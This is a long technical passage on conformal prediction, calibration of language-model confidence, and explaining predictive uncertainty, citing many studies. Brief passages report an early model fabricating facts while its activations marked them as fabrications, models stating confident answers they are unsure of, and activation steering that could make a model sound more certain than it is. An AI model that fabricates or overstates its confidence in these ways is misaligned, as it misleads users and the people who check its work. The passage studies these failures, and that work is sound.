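Zhong and colleagues find two causes, which need different remedies. When a group's outcomes are harder to predict, its scores are larger, so a cut-off set for the whole population is too low for that group. Collecting more calibration cases from the same population doesn't correct this. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) illustrates the problem with a straight line fitted to a curve, where coverage at particular points stays off target even with unlimited data.

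Developers can address this by setting a separate cut-off for each group, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction, but a rare group may have too few calibration cases. A 90% target needs at least nine cases from the group and a 95% target needs 19. With fewer, the required score doesn't exist and the standard method gives an infinite interval. Developers who use the group's largest score instead get coverage of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 83% with five cases. In the smaller cohort, separate cut-offs with a 95% target covered only 58% of visits by people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. The shared cut-off covered 96%.

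Zhong and colleagues' fix is to pool scores from repeated splits of the data, calibrate by group, and never let a group's interval be narrower than the shared one. This raised coverage for the group with the highest dementia ratings to 90%, with intervals about twice as wide as the shared ones. The wider intervals are less convenient for a clinician, but they correctly show that the forecasts for these patients were worse.

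### Coverage for every individual

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like her, but conformal prediction doesn't give one. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists the belief that it does as a common misconception. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can give this guarantee without assumptions about the population. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every combination of features, whatever the population, must produce intervals that are infinitely long on average for almost every patient whose exact combination has zero probability of recurring. Continuous measurements such as weight and blood pressure create such combinations. No calibration patient has exactly her measurements, so unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, we can't rule out that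 people with those measurements have different outcomes.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Then, even if all the errors fall on one such group, they affect at most 5% of its members. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions. The intervals are very wide because the requirement applies to every group that anyone could define, however odd.

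Guarantees for groups are practical if someone names the groups in advance. Mondrian prediction requires groups that don't overlap, but a patient may be over 80, female and diabetic. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, replace the single cut-off with one that depends on all the groups a person belongs to. The basic version of their method gives each group at least the target coverage. The excess is at most *d* / ((*n* + 1)*p*), where *d* is the number of groups, *n* is the number of calibration cases and *p* is the group's share of the population. With 999 calibration cases, five groups and a 90% target, a group with a tenth of the population gets between 90% and 95% coverage. With 20 groups, the upper limit rises above 100%, so it no longer rules out sets that contain every possible answer.

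These are still averages over a group, and an auditor has to check them with the group's own cases. With 100 people, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the auditor could easily miss a shortfall of 5 points. Bounds that hold for any population are even looser. With 1,000 calibration cases and 100 people in the group, the 95% confidence bound in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) allows measured coverage almost 20 points below target, even if the group is no harder to predict than anyone else.

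### When the population changes

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose half of the calibration patients are over 60, and coverage is 85% for them and 95% for younger patients. At a clinic where 80% of patients are over 60, overall coverage falls from 90% to 87%, even though coverage within each age group is unchanged.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change of this kind. The provider counts each older calibration patient 1.6 times and each younger one 0.4 times, so that the calibration sample resembles the new clinic, and takes the cut-off from the weighted scores. Gibbs and colleagues note that earlier versions required the provider to know the shift or estimate it from unlabelled cases, and handled one shift at a time. Their method covers a whole family of shifts chosen in advance. It doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for other shifts, but it can estimate the actual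 coverage. Reweighting is valid only if patients with the same features still have the same chances of each outcome, so it won't help if a new strain of pneumonia looks different on X-rays.

Online methods don't assume that the population stays the same. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting a system's working error rate after each outcome. To aim for 90% coverage, for example, the system might lower the rate by 0.9 points after a miss, which makes the next sets larger, and raise it by 0.1 points after a success. These adjustments balance when one case in ten is a miss, so coverage over a long period approaches 90% however the population changes. But the misses may cluster just after a change, when people most need a warning. The system also has to learn outcomes quickly, which is possible for tomorrow's temperature but not for a ten-year risk of heart disease.

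*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a second model to estimate where the first is reliable. It then calibrates the prediction sets so that coverage holds separately for cases with low and high estimated reliability. This focuses the protection on the cases where the first model is weakest.

The Washington Post's *elex-live-model* estimates on election night how many votes remain uncounted and how they will split, with intervals from conformal prediction. It compares the results so far with a historical baseline and adjusts for demographics. In the 2020 presidential election, the newspaper used a model based on Stanford research, according to Stanford University (2021). *Election modeling in 2024*, by Cherian, Bronner and Candès, describes a later version that combines two forecasts, one based on shifts in voters' preferences and one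 on how the count is progressing.

Exchangeability is doubtful here because rural counties may report first, and they are a poor calibration sample for cities. But the final count soon reveals every outcome, so anyone who saved the intervals can check whether they contained the results. This check gives less evidence than the number of counties suggests, because a late national swing would push many counties outside their intervals together.

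### Why a set is large

A list of three diagnoses may mean that the X-ray fits all three, or that the model is bad at reading X-rays. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2025) shows why the standard method can't separate these explanations. For a numerical prediction, the score is |noise + model error|. An error of 6 mmHg gets the same score whether the patient's blood pressure fluctuates by that much or the model is consistently wrong by that much. The cut-off then mixes both kinds of error across all patients.

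A weak model can therefore meet its coverage target by returning large sets. *MRC-Net*, a system that identifies plant diseases, ranked the correct label first for only 39% of images in one dataset of field photographs. Its sets still included the correct label for 91% of images, with an average of 2.68 labels per set. On two other datasets, coverage was about 90% with an average of close to one label. The developers attribute the larger sets to difficult photographs, but set size alone can't show whether a plant expert would have found those photographs difficult.

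A large prediction set is better evidence that the model is unsure than that the image is ambiguous. *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Hagos and Lundström, 2025) compared set sizes with the number of different labels that people gave each image, using eight models, four datasets and three conformal methods. The correlations ranged from about −0.03 to 0.41. Set size usually had a much stronger correlation, up to 0.95, with how evenly the model spread its own probabilities. The number of different labels is a crude measure of ambiguity, since one careless person out of 50 can add a label, but a measure based on how often people chose each label gave similar results where the data allowed it. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the labels of several experts and found that the sets reliably contained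 the true class but often also included unlikely ones.

Small sets can also mislead. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues point out in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) that standard intervals can be too narrow where training data are scarce, because the cut-off mainly reflects the common cases. Their method, EPICSCORE, uses part of the calibration data to estimate how large the scores are likely to be for each kind of case, and how uncertain that estimate is. It widens the intervals where data are scarce and keeps the overall guarantee.

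Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, offer a test of whether a particular answer reflects a lack of knowledge. They add the new case to the data with one of its possible labels, update the model, and measure how far the probability of that label rises. A model with plenty of relevant data barely moves. For Bayesian models, they prove that

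variance among models = average probability of the label × rise in that probability

In the ensemble where half the models give 5% and half give 95%, the variance is 0.2025 and the average is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives a rise of 0.405, so a single invented label would move the ensemble's average from 50% to 90.5%. If every model gives 50%, the same label would not change the average. The equation is exact only for true Bayesian updating, which is intractable for neural networks and has to be approximated there. The resulting measure did as well as the best existing measures of epistemic uncertainty in many of the paper's tests.

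## What a language model's confidence score measures

Conformal prediction works with any score, but its prediction sets are small only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones. For language models, developers use at least five different quantities as the score and call all of them "confidence".

| Quantity | What a tester needs | Added cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities from the provider | None |
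| Stated percentage | The text of the reply | A few more words |
| Agreement among repeated answers | The text of several replies | One full answer per repeat |
| Second query: "Is this answer correct?" | Probabilities for "yes" and "no" | One short query |
| Classifier on internal activations | The model itself and thousands of answers marked right or wrong | Little, after training |

### Five quantities with one name

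A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which isn't the probability that the answer is true. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 55% to "Canberra", 35% to "It's Canberra" and 10% to "Sydney". The first two are the same correct answer, so that answer has a probability of 90%, but neither wording scores above 55%. Long answers also score low whatever they contain, since 20 tokens at 95% each multiply to about 36%. Developers can avoid both problems by offering lettered options and reading the probability of each letter. However, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of commercial models often withhold these probabilities.

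When a chatbot is asked how confident it is, it generates a percentage the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues collected ten responses to each training question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated percentages do.

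Asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers vary gives an estimate of uncertainty without access to the model's probabilities. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring how much they vary. If a model answers "Canberra" five times, "It's Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once, the entropy is 1.36 bits across wordings but only 0.47 bits across meanings.

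Replies can also agree and be wrong. Suppose a shop raises a £100 price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The final price is £96. Suppose also that a model answers £100 nine times in ten. If it is asked five times, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that every reply will be £100, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. There is a 99% chance that most of the five replies will be wrong. Asking more often would only give a better estimate of how strongly the model favours £100.

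Gulati and Wunder (2026) report in *Auditing the Judge* that taking the most common of five answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, raised accuracy on 1,308 school mathematics problems from 82.5% to 89.5%. This voting corrected 120 wrong answers and replaced 28 right ones with wrong ones.

A developer can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. The score is then

p(yes) = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

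If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.15, with the rest on other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. A model may repeat its mistake when it checks its own work. Gulati and Wunder also cite evidence that models used as judges favour long answers and their own answers.

A developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Because the probe learns from answers to certain kinds of question, it may fail on others.

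### Stated confidence in frontier models

Large commercial models state more varied confidence percentages than the small ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 of the large models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested an answer and a confidence percentage. Some questions required spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

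Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all the confidence levels it stated were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so each score should be compared with the score from always stating the same percentage, equal to overall accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and always stating 82.7% would have scored 0.143. Varying its percentages improved its score by 0.040, to about 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for always stating 70.5%. The two overall scores are almost equal, but varying the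 percentages improved the volunteer's score by more than twice as much. One volunteer is too few to generalize about people.

More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one. Some of the scores also reflect refusals, which the researchers counted as a random guess at 25%. Several models declined to quote single words from books on copyright grounds, and those refusals don't measure how well the models estimate their own accuracy.

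Newer models still have the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. On factual questions without web access, it was 11% more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its rate of wrong answers was also 6% higher. That test gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is far too low for a user who would be badly harmed by a wrong answer. Anthropic describes a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong answers.

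### A confidence field computed from the probabilities

Some newer models don't generate text. A developer sends a case description and a question with a fixed list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option in a single step. Companies sell these "decision models" for jobs such as routing requests and screening for attacks. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven of them, all with downloadable weights, using Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

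Along with the probabilities, Ollama returns a number called "confidence". Delaunay found that the software computes it from the probabilities alone, using a formula that changed between two versions. For *K* options with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*<sub>K</sub>, version 0.40.13 used

confidence = 1 − H(*p*) / ln *K*

where H(*p*) is the entropy, here with natural logarithms. Version 0.40.16 used

confidence = (largest *p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

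For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the first formula gives 0.632 and the second gives 0.844, and neither number is the probability that the answer is correct. A company that referred every case below 0.8 to a person would have referred this one before the update and decided it automatically afterwards, although the model and its probabilities had not changed.

With a fixed number of options, the second formula ranks cases exactly as the largest probability does, so it adds no information. It becomes misleading if a developer merges options afterwards. One of Delaunay's benchmarks asks only whether one sentence follows from another, but the models chose among "follows", "neutral" and "contradicts". Suppose these get probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. After the last two are merged, "does not follow" wins with 0.60, but the software has already computed a confidence of 0.10 from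 the 0.40 for "follows". If the probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, "does not follow" is certain, but the confidence is only 0.25. For all seven models, this confidence score was worse than the merged probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Answers could also change when a developer asked two questions in one request, which the official documentation encourages because it saves computation. Delaunay sent 900 inputs with a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question, first in separate requests and then in the same one.

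| Model | Multiple-choice answers changed | Yes-or-no answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| d1-3B | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Tev1-4B | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Nimble-9B | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Clef-27B | 0.8% | 13.7% |

No order of questions kept the answers stable for every model. In a smaller test, putting the yes-or-no question first lowered the rate of changed yes-or-no answers from 13.1% to 0.9% for Clef-Flash-9B but raised it from 4.9% to 10.9% for Nimble-9B. Adding an irrelevant question, "Is the text written in English?", changed almost nothing, so the cause is the other question's content, not the request's length. Laya-421M was stable only because Ollama processes its questions separately. Tev1-0.8B changed many of its yes-or-no answers under the older version of Ollama.

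Wording also affected calibration. Delaunay asked whether patients in invented emergency notes needed "immediate care", and counted yes as correct only for the most severe of three groups. Most models answered yes for the urgent middle group too, which is a reasonable reading of the question. When the question explicitly excluded urgent patients, Tev1-4B's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 88.7% and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 26.9 to 7.0 percentage points.

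Delaunay also compared token probabilities with stated ones in two ordinary language models, and neither was reliably better. On pairs of sentences, Gemma4-8B had an ECE of 28.6 points with token probabilities and 3.9 with stated ones. On the emergency notes, its ECE was 0.3 with token probabilities and 16.3 with stated ones. For Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities were better calibrated on both tasks. They were also faster, taking about 0.12 seconds per pair of sentences compared with 1.5 seconds for stated probabilities.

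Letting Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing before answering took about 18 seconds per pair. In a test of detecting malicious instructions, the model's reasoning also reached the length limit before it gave an answer on 39% of attacks but only 3% of harmless requests. The test counted a missing answer as "harmless", so those attacks got through.

A buyer can turn these findings into a short series of checks:

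1. Recompute the confidence field from the returned probabilities. If one formula reproduces it every time, it isn't independent evidence.
2. Keep a fixed set of inputs and rerun them after every software update.
3. Ask each question alone, together with the others and in a different order, and shuffle the options. Count the answers that change.
4. Merge options before computing confidence or setting a threshold.
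5. Write into each yes-or-no question which borderline cases count as "no".
6. Cut a reply short on purpose and make sure the case goes to a person.

The first three tests take little work because they don't require knowing any correct answers. If the answer doesn't change for any of 300 inputs, the true rate of change is probably below 1%. The tests have to be run on the buyer's own software, because Delaunay tested only Ollama on one computer, and hosted services may compute confidence differently.

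### Choosing which answers to review

A model's reply can leave out information that its activations contain. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text and found cases where an early version of Claude Opus 5 invented facts while its activations represented them as fabrications. These cases came largely from transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common such fabrication is.

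Gulati and Wunder tested whether such information helps when people can check only a few answers. Three open models solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and MATH, a harder set, and each model then judged its own answers. The researchers ranked the answers by p(yes) and separately by a probe that read the activations from the same judging step. The probe averaged five small neural networks trained on the 32 attention heads (components of the model) that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data.

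The table gives the share of all wrong answers that a reviewer would catch by checking the 5% ranked most likely to be wrong.

| Model and problems | Answers that were wrong | Caught with p(yes) | Caught with the probe | Most that 5% could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
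| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

Both scores beat random selection, which would catch 5%, and the probe did better in all six settings. The last column follows from the error rate. When almost half the answers are wrong, checking 5% of them can't find more than about a tenth of the errors. The probe reached that limit for Llama on MATH, so practically every answer it selected was wrong.

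A good ranking doesn't make the remaining answers safe, however. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, *b* the share reviewed and *R* the share of errors caught, then the error rate among unreviewed answers is

π(1 − *R*) / (1 − *b*)

For Gemma on GSM8K, this is 3.3% with the probe and 4.7% with p(yes). For Llama on MATH, it is still about 47% with the probe.

Developers usually report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (the c-statistic from the heart-attack example). The AUROC averages over all amounts of review, so two scores with similar AUROCs can catch different shares of the errors at the amount a buyer plans. For Qwen on GSM8K, p(yes) had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a difference that chance could explain, but at 5% review the probe caught 9 percentage points more of the errors.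 At 20% review, the probe had no clear advantage for either Qwen or Gemma on GSM8K. A buyer should ask for the share of errors caught at the amount of review they plan to do.

The probe's advantage also depended on being tested under conditions like those it was trained in. When the researchers trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell in all six tests, by between 0.04 and 0.27, and p(yes) did better than the probe in five. The models' numerical precision and the limit on reply length changed along with the problems, so it is unclear which change lowered the AUROC. A buyer without labelled answers from its own setting is better off using p(yes).

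Even the in-domain comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers and p(yes) uses none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a classifier trained on p(yes) and other outputs would be a fairer comparison. For Llama on MATH, a classifier that used only seven surface features, such as the number of words and digits, had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.696 for the model's own judgement, even though the classifier was trained on GSM8K.

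The probe may also detect the model's assessment of an answer instead of its truth, because a model usually assesses its correct answers as correct in the data used to train the probe. The two differ when a model is confidently wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs a warning. Gulati and Wunder did not test the probe on cases where the two conflict, so their results don't show which one it detects.

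### Training models to state honest confidence

Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good responses, can make stated confidence worse or better depending on the reward. If only correctness counts, a wrong answer earns the same with 99% confidence as with 10%. A method called RLCR adds a penalty based on the Brier score. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

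*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

A right answer stated with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong one gets −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. As with any Brier score, the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance *p* of being right. That reward is *p*², so more accurate answers still increase it.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, the training corrected the model's average confidence more than its confidence in individual answers. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't improve, so its percentages separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. After training, its average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, although its success rate was 39.1% lower.

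They trace this to the few high percentages the model gave before training. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the percentages the model tries, each in proportion to how often the model gives it. Suppose a model gives "95%" in 98% of its replies to a type of question it gets right 40% of the time. Answering "40%" would get a higher reward, but the model almost never does so, and training barely reinforces it. In their analysis, if one value appears in all but a share ε of the replies, the total adjustment in a step is at most proportional to 2ε, which is 0.04 here.

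A remedy called CalibSFT teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning. The developer has the model answer each question 50 times, then sets each response's target confidence by averaging the success rate on that question with the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 for the right responses and (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3 for the wrong ones, and the average over all 50 is 0.6. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learns low confidence from its wrong responses, but the training leaves out their reasoning so that it doesn't learn to copy the errors. Adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026)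 found that calibration training in a small model, Llama-3-8B, moved wrong answers from high to low stated confidence instead of lowering every percentage equally. Neither result shows how well such training works in the largest commercial models.

Developers can also change a model's stated confidence without retraining it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one that controls the stated percentage. The paper's method measures the accuracy signal and adjusts the activations until the stated percentage matches it, which greatly reduced calibration error. A provider could use the same kind of adjustment to make a model sound more certain than its accuracy justifies, so a buyer has to repeat any calibration test on the version in use.

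## Explaining why a model is uncertain and what would change it

A confidence score can give a doctor reason to doubt an answer without showing her what to check. An explanation of the answer may not help either, because the features that determine a prediction can differ from those that determine how uncertain it is. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give an example in which the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean *X* and standard deviation *Z*. The best prediction is *X*, so a standard explanation attributes the prediction entirely to *X*, even though only *Z* affects how far the outcome is likely to be from the prediction.

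A feature can also affect both the prediction and its uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unusually large house. Its size drives the predicted price and makes the prediction uncertain, because the training data include few houses that large.

Explanations of a model's answer seem less reliable when the model is unsure. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested SHAP, a common method of scoring each feature's contribution to a prediction, by replacing the highest-scoring features with typical values. This shifted predictions where epistemic uncertainty was low but barely changed them where it was high, so in the uncertain cases SHAP had not found the features that mattered. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) recommends explaining the answer when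 a model is confident and the uncertainty when it isn't.

### The smallest change that makes a model confident

Antorán and colleagues' method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), looks for an input that is close to the original but leaves the model much more certain. It minimises

uncertainty about the new input + λ × distance from the original input

where λ sets how heavily to penalise large changes. An unrestricted search might suggest a loan applicant aged −10, or add meaningless noise to an image. CLUE therefore uses a second model, which compresses each input into a few numbers and rebuilds a realistic input from them. The search has four steps:

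1. Compress the uncertain input.
2. Adjust the compressed numbers, rebuild an input and calculate the sum above.
3. Repeat until the sum stops falling, up to 35 times.
4. Show the user which features changed. A continuous feature counts only if it moved by at least 15 percentile points.

Different starting points can lead to different explanations, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends the method to return a set of alternatives. The second model can also introduce errors. If it can't reproduce a detail of the original, that detail appears among the changes even though it didn't contribute to the uncertainty.

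To test CLUE, Antorán and colleagues showed machine-learning students one profile about which a model was uncertain and one about which it was certain, then asked them to predict whether the model would be certain about a third. In one question about reoffending, the first two profiles differed in race, earlier reoffending and number of convictions. Students were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain profile, and 62% of the time when it had been chosen either by other people or at random. When it came from a simpler method that follows the steepest local fall in uncertainty, they were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing. Only ten students took each version, and the study did not test whether doctors or loan applicants could use CLUE to find a mistake.

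### Dividing the uncertainty among features

Watson and colleagues instead give each feature a share of the uncertainty. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among a team. A feature's share is the average change in uncertainty when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Suppose a tool uses only neck circumference and age. Its predictions have an average entropy of 0.60 bits over all patients, 0.80 over patients with this woman's neck measurement, 0.65 over patients of her age, and 0.95 for her own combination. Her neck measurement adds 0.20 bits if it is considered first and 0.30 if it is considered second, so its share is the average of the two, 0.25. Her age adds 0.05 if considered first and 0.15 if second, so its share is 0.10. The shares add up to 0.35 bits, the difference between her entropy and the average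 over all patients.

*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a positive share means more uncertainty than the population average. If a tool were equally unsure about everyone, the shares would add up to zero, and a patient could receive an explanation that identified no source of uncertainty even though the prediction was no better than a coin toss.

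Watson and colleagues added noise to one feature in each of four datasets, and their method correctly gave the altered features large shares of the uncertainty. In a film review, it traced a classifier's uncertainty to the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". With 40 features, computing a share exactly involves more than 500 billion combinations of features, so software has to sample them.

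### Passages that agree or conflict

An unrelated method, also called CLUE, explains why a language model is uncertain when it checks a claim against several documents (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*). If one trial found that a vitamin prevents colds and another found no effect, the explanation should point to that conflict.

The method first computes the entropy of the fact-checking model's probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". It then finds pairs of passages strongly linked by the model's attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different parts of a text. A language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The fact-checking model then receives the three strongest pairs and describes how they affect its certainty. A second version also steers the model's attention towards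 those passages while it writes.

Twelve people ranked explanations from the two versions of Sun and colleagues' CLUE and from a plain prompt. One of the CLUE versions came first for overall quality 68% of the time, but random ranking would produce 67%, because they supplied two of the three explanations. The results for helpfulness (73%) and avoiding redundancy (76%) are better evidence that people preferred them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used CLUE in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, after minor edits to the explanations. CLUE covers only agreement and conflict in the evidence, so it can't point to a document that nobody supplied.

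### Inputs given as ranges

Sometimes the user already knows what is uncertain, like Gray's patient whose cough has lasted between three weeks and two months. Suppose the software accepts that range, and the clinic orders a chest X-ray if the risk of serious disease is at least 30%, using this invented score:

log-odds = −3 + 0.2 × weeks of coughing + 1 if the patient smokes

The risk is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−log-odds</sup>). For a smoker, three weeks gives log-odds of −1.4 and a risk of 20%. Two months, or about 8.7 weeks, gives log-odds of −0.26 and a risk of 44%. Risk rises steadily with duration, so durations between these two give risks in the interval [20%, 44%].

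With a threshold of 15% or 50%, the decision would be the same throughout the interval, so no one would need a more exact answer. With a threshold of 30%, the decision changes at about 5.8 weeks. The software can therefore ask whether the cough began more or less than six weeks ago, which the patient may be able to work out from a holiday or a birthday. If the form accepted only one number and she entered the midpoint, her estimated risk would be 30.4%. She would get the X-ray, and nothing on the screen would show that a cough one day shorter would have reversed the decision.

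When several inputs are uncertain, the software has to find the lowest and highest risks across all their combinations. This can make the interval too wide if some combinations are impossible, for example if a fever and a cough must have started on the same day.

Training records can contain ranges too. Developers often replace each range with a single value to use standard software. In *Logistic Regression Through the Veil of Imprecise Data*, Gray and Ferson (2021) instead keep the ranges when fitting the model. Like using imprecise probabilities, this preserves the epistemic uncertainty that single values would hide.

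### Which missing fact to obtain

Extra information is most useful when it could change the decision. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes a model of clinical decisions with two outer thresholds. The clinician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and tests first between the two.

To choose among tests, she can calculate the value of information, which is the expected harm of deciding now minus the expected harm of deciding after the test. Suppose a patient's risk is 24%, a missed case does 7 units of harm and a needless X-ray does 3, which again puts the threshold at 30%. Without further tests, the doctor orders no X-ray, and the expected harm is 0.24 × 7 = 1.68. Two tests are available:

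| Test | Risk after the test | Average fall in entropy | Expected harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 29% (80% of the time) or 4% (20%) | 0.05 bits | 1.68 | 0 |
| Breathing test | 32% or 16%, equally likely | 0.03 bits | 1.58 | 0.10 |

The blood test removes about twice as much uncertainty as the breathing test, but it would not change this decision because the risk stays below 30% with either result. The breathing test is worth doing if it costs less than 0.10 units. The feature that contributes most to a model's uncertainty is therefore not always the one most worth measuring.

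A simpler measure is the same-decision probability, the chance that the decision would stay the same after new information. It is 100% for the blood test and 50% for the breathing test. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) presents it as a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. The measure doesn't require anyone to put numbers on harm, but it doesn't account for how much harm a changed decision would avoid.

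Checking missing facts one at a time can overlook a pair that would change the result together. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) gives an example with a threshold of 50%. Learning one missing fact could raise the probability to at most 42%, and learning another could raise it to at most 44%, but learning both could raise it above 50%.

### Testing an explanation of uncertainty

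If an explanation correctly blames a feature or a missing fact, supplying the right value should improve the model's answers. An auditor with a reference set can test this in four steps:

1. Record the model's uncertainty and whether its answer is right.
2. Correct the feature, or supply the fact, that the explanation blames.
3. Measure the uncertainty and accuracy again.
4. Repeat the test with a different feature or fact chosen at random.

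The random choice is a control, because extra information may help regardless of which cause of uncertainty the explanation identifies. Accuracy matters because false information can also make a model confident. A good correction can also increase uncertainty in a particular case. In the sleep apnoea example, changing the suspicious neck measurement from 24 cm to 32 cm raised the estimated risk from 31% to 44%, which is closer to an even chance. The auditor should therefore judge the results over many cases.

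Supplying missing facts reduces uncertainty and improves accuracy, on average, for some language models. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, Van Buuren (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 400 questions about separate passages, ten times each, with different amounts of the passage included. Including the full passage reduced entropy by about 80% compared with leaving it out, and accuracy rose as more of the passage became available. But for 41 questions, the model consistently gave a wrong answer without the passage and the right one with it. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for, it named the Asian football body until it saw a passage about American football. Explaining the model's uncertainty could not have helped with these questions, because the model showed no uncertainty when it was wrong.

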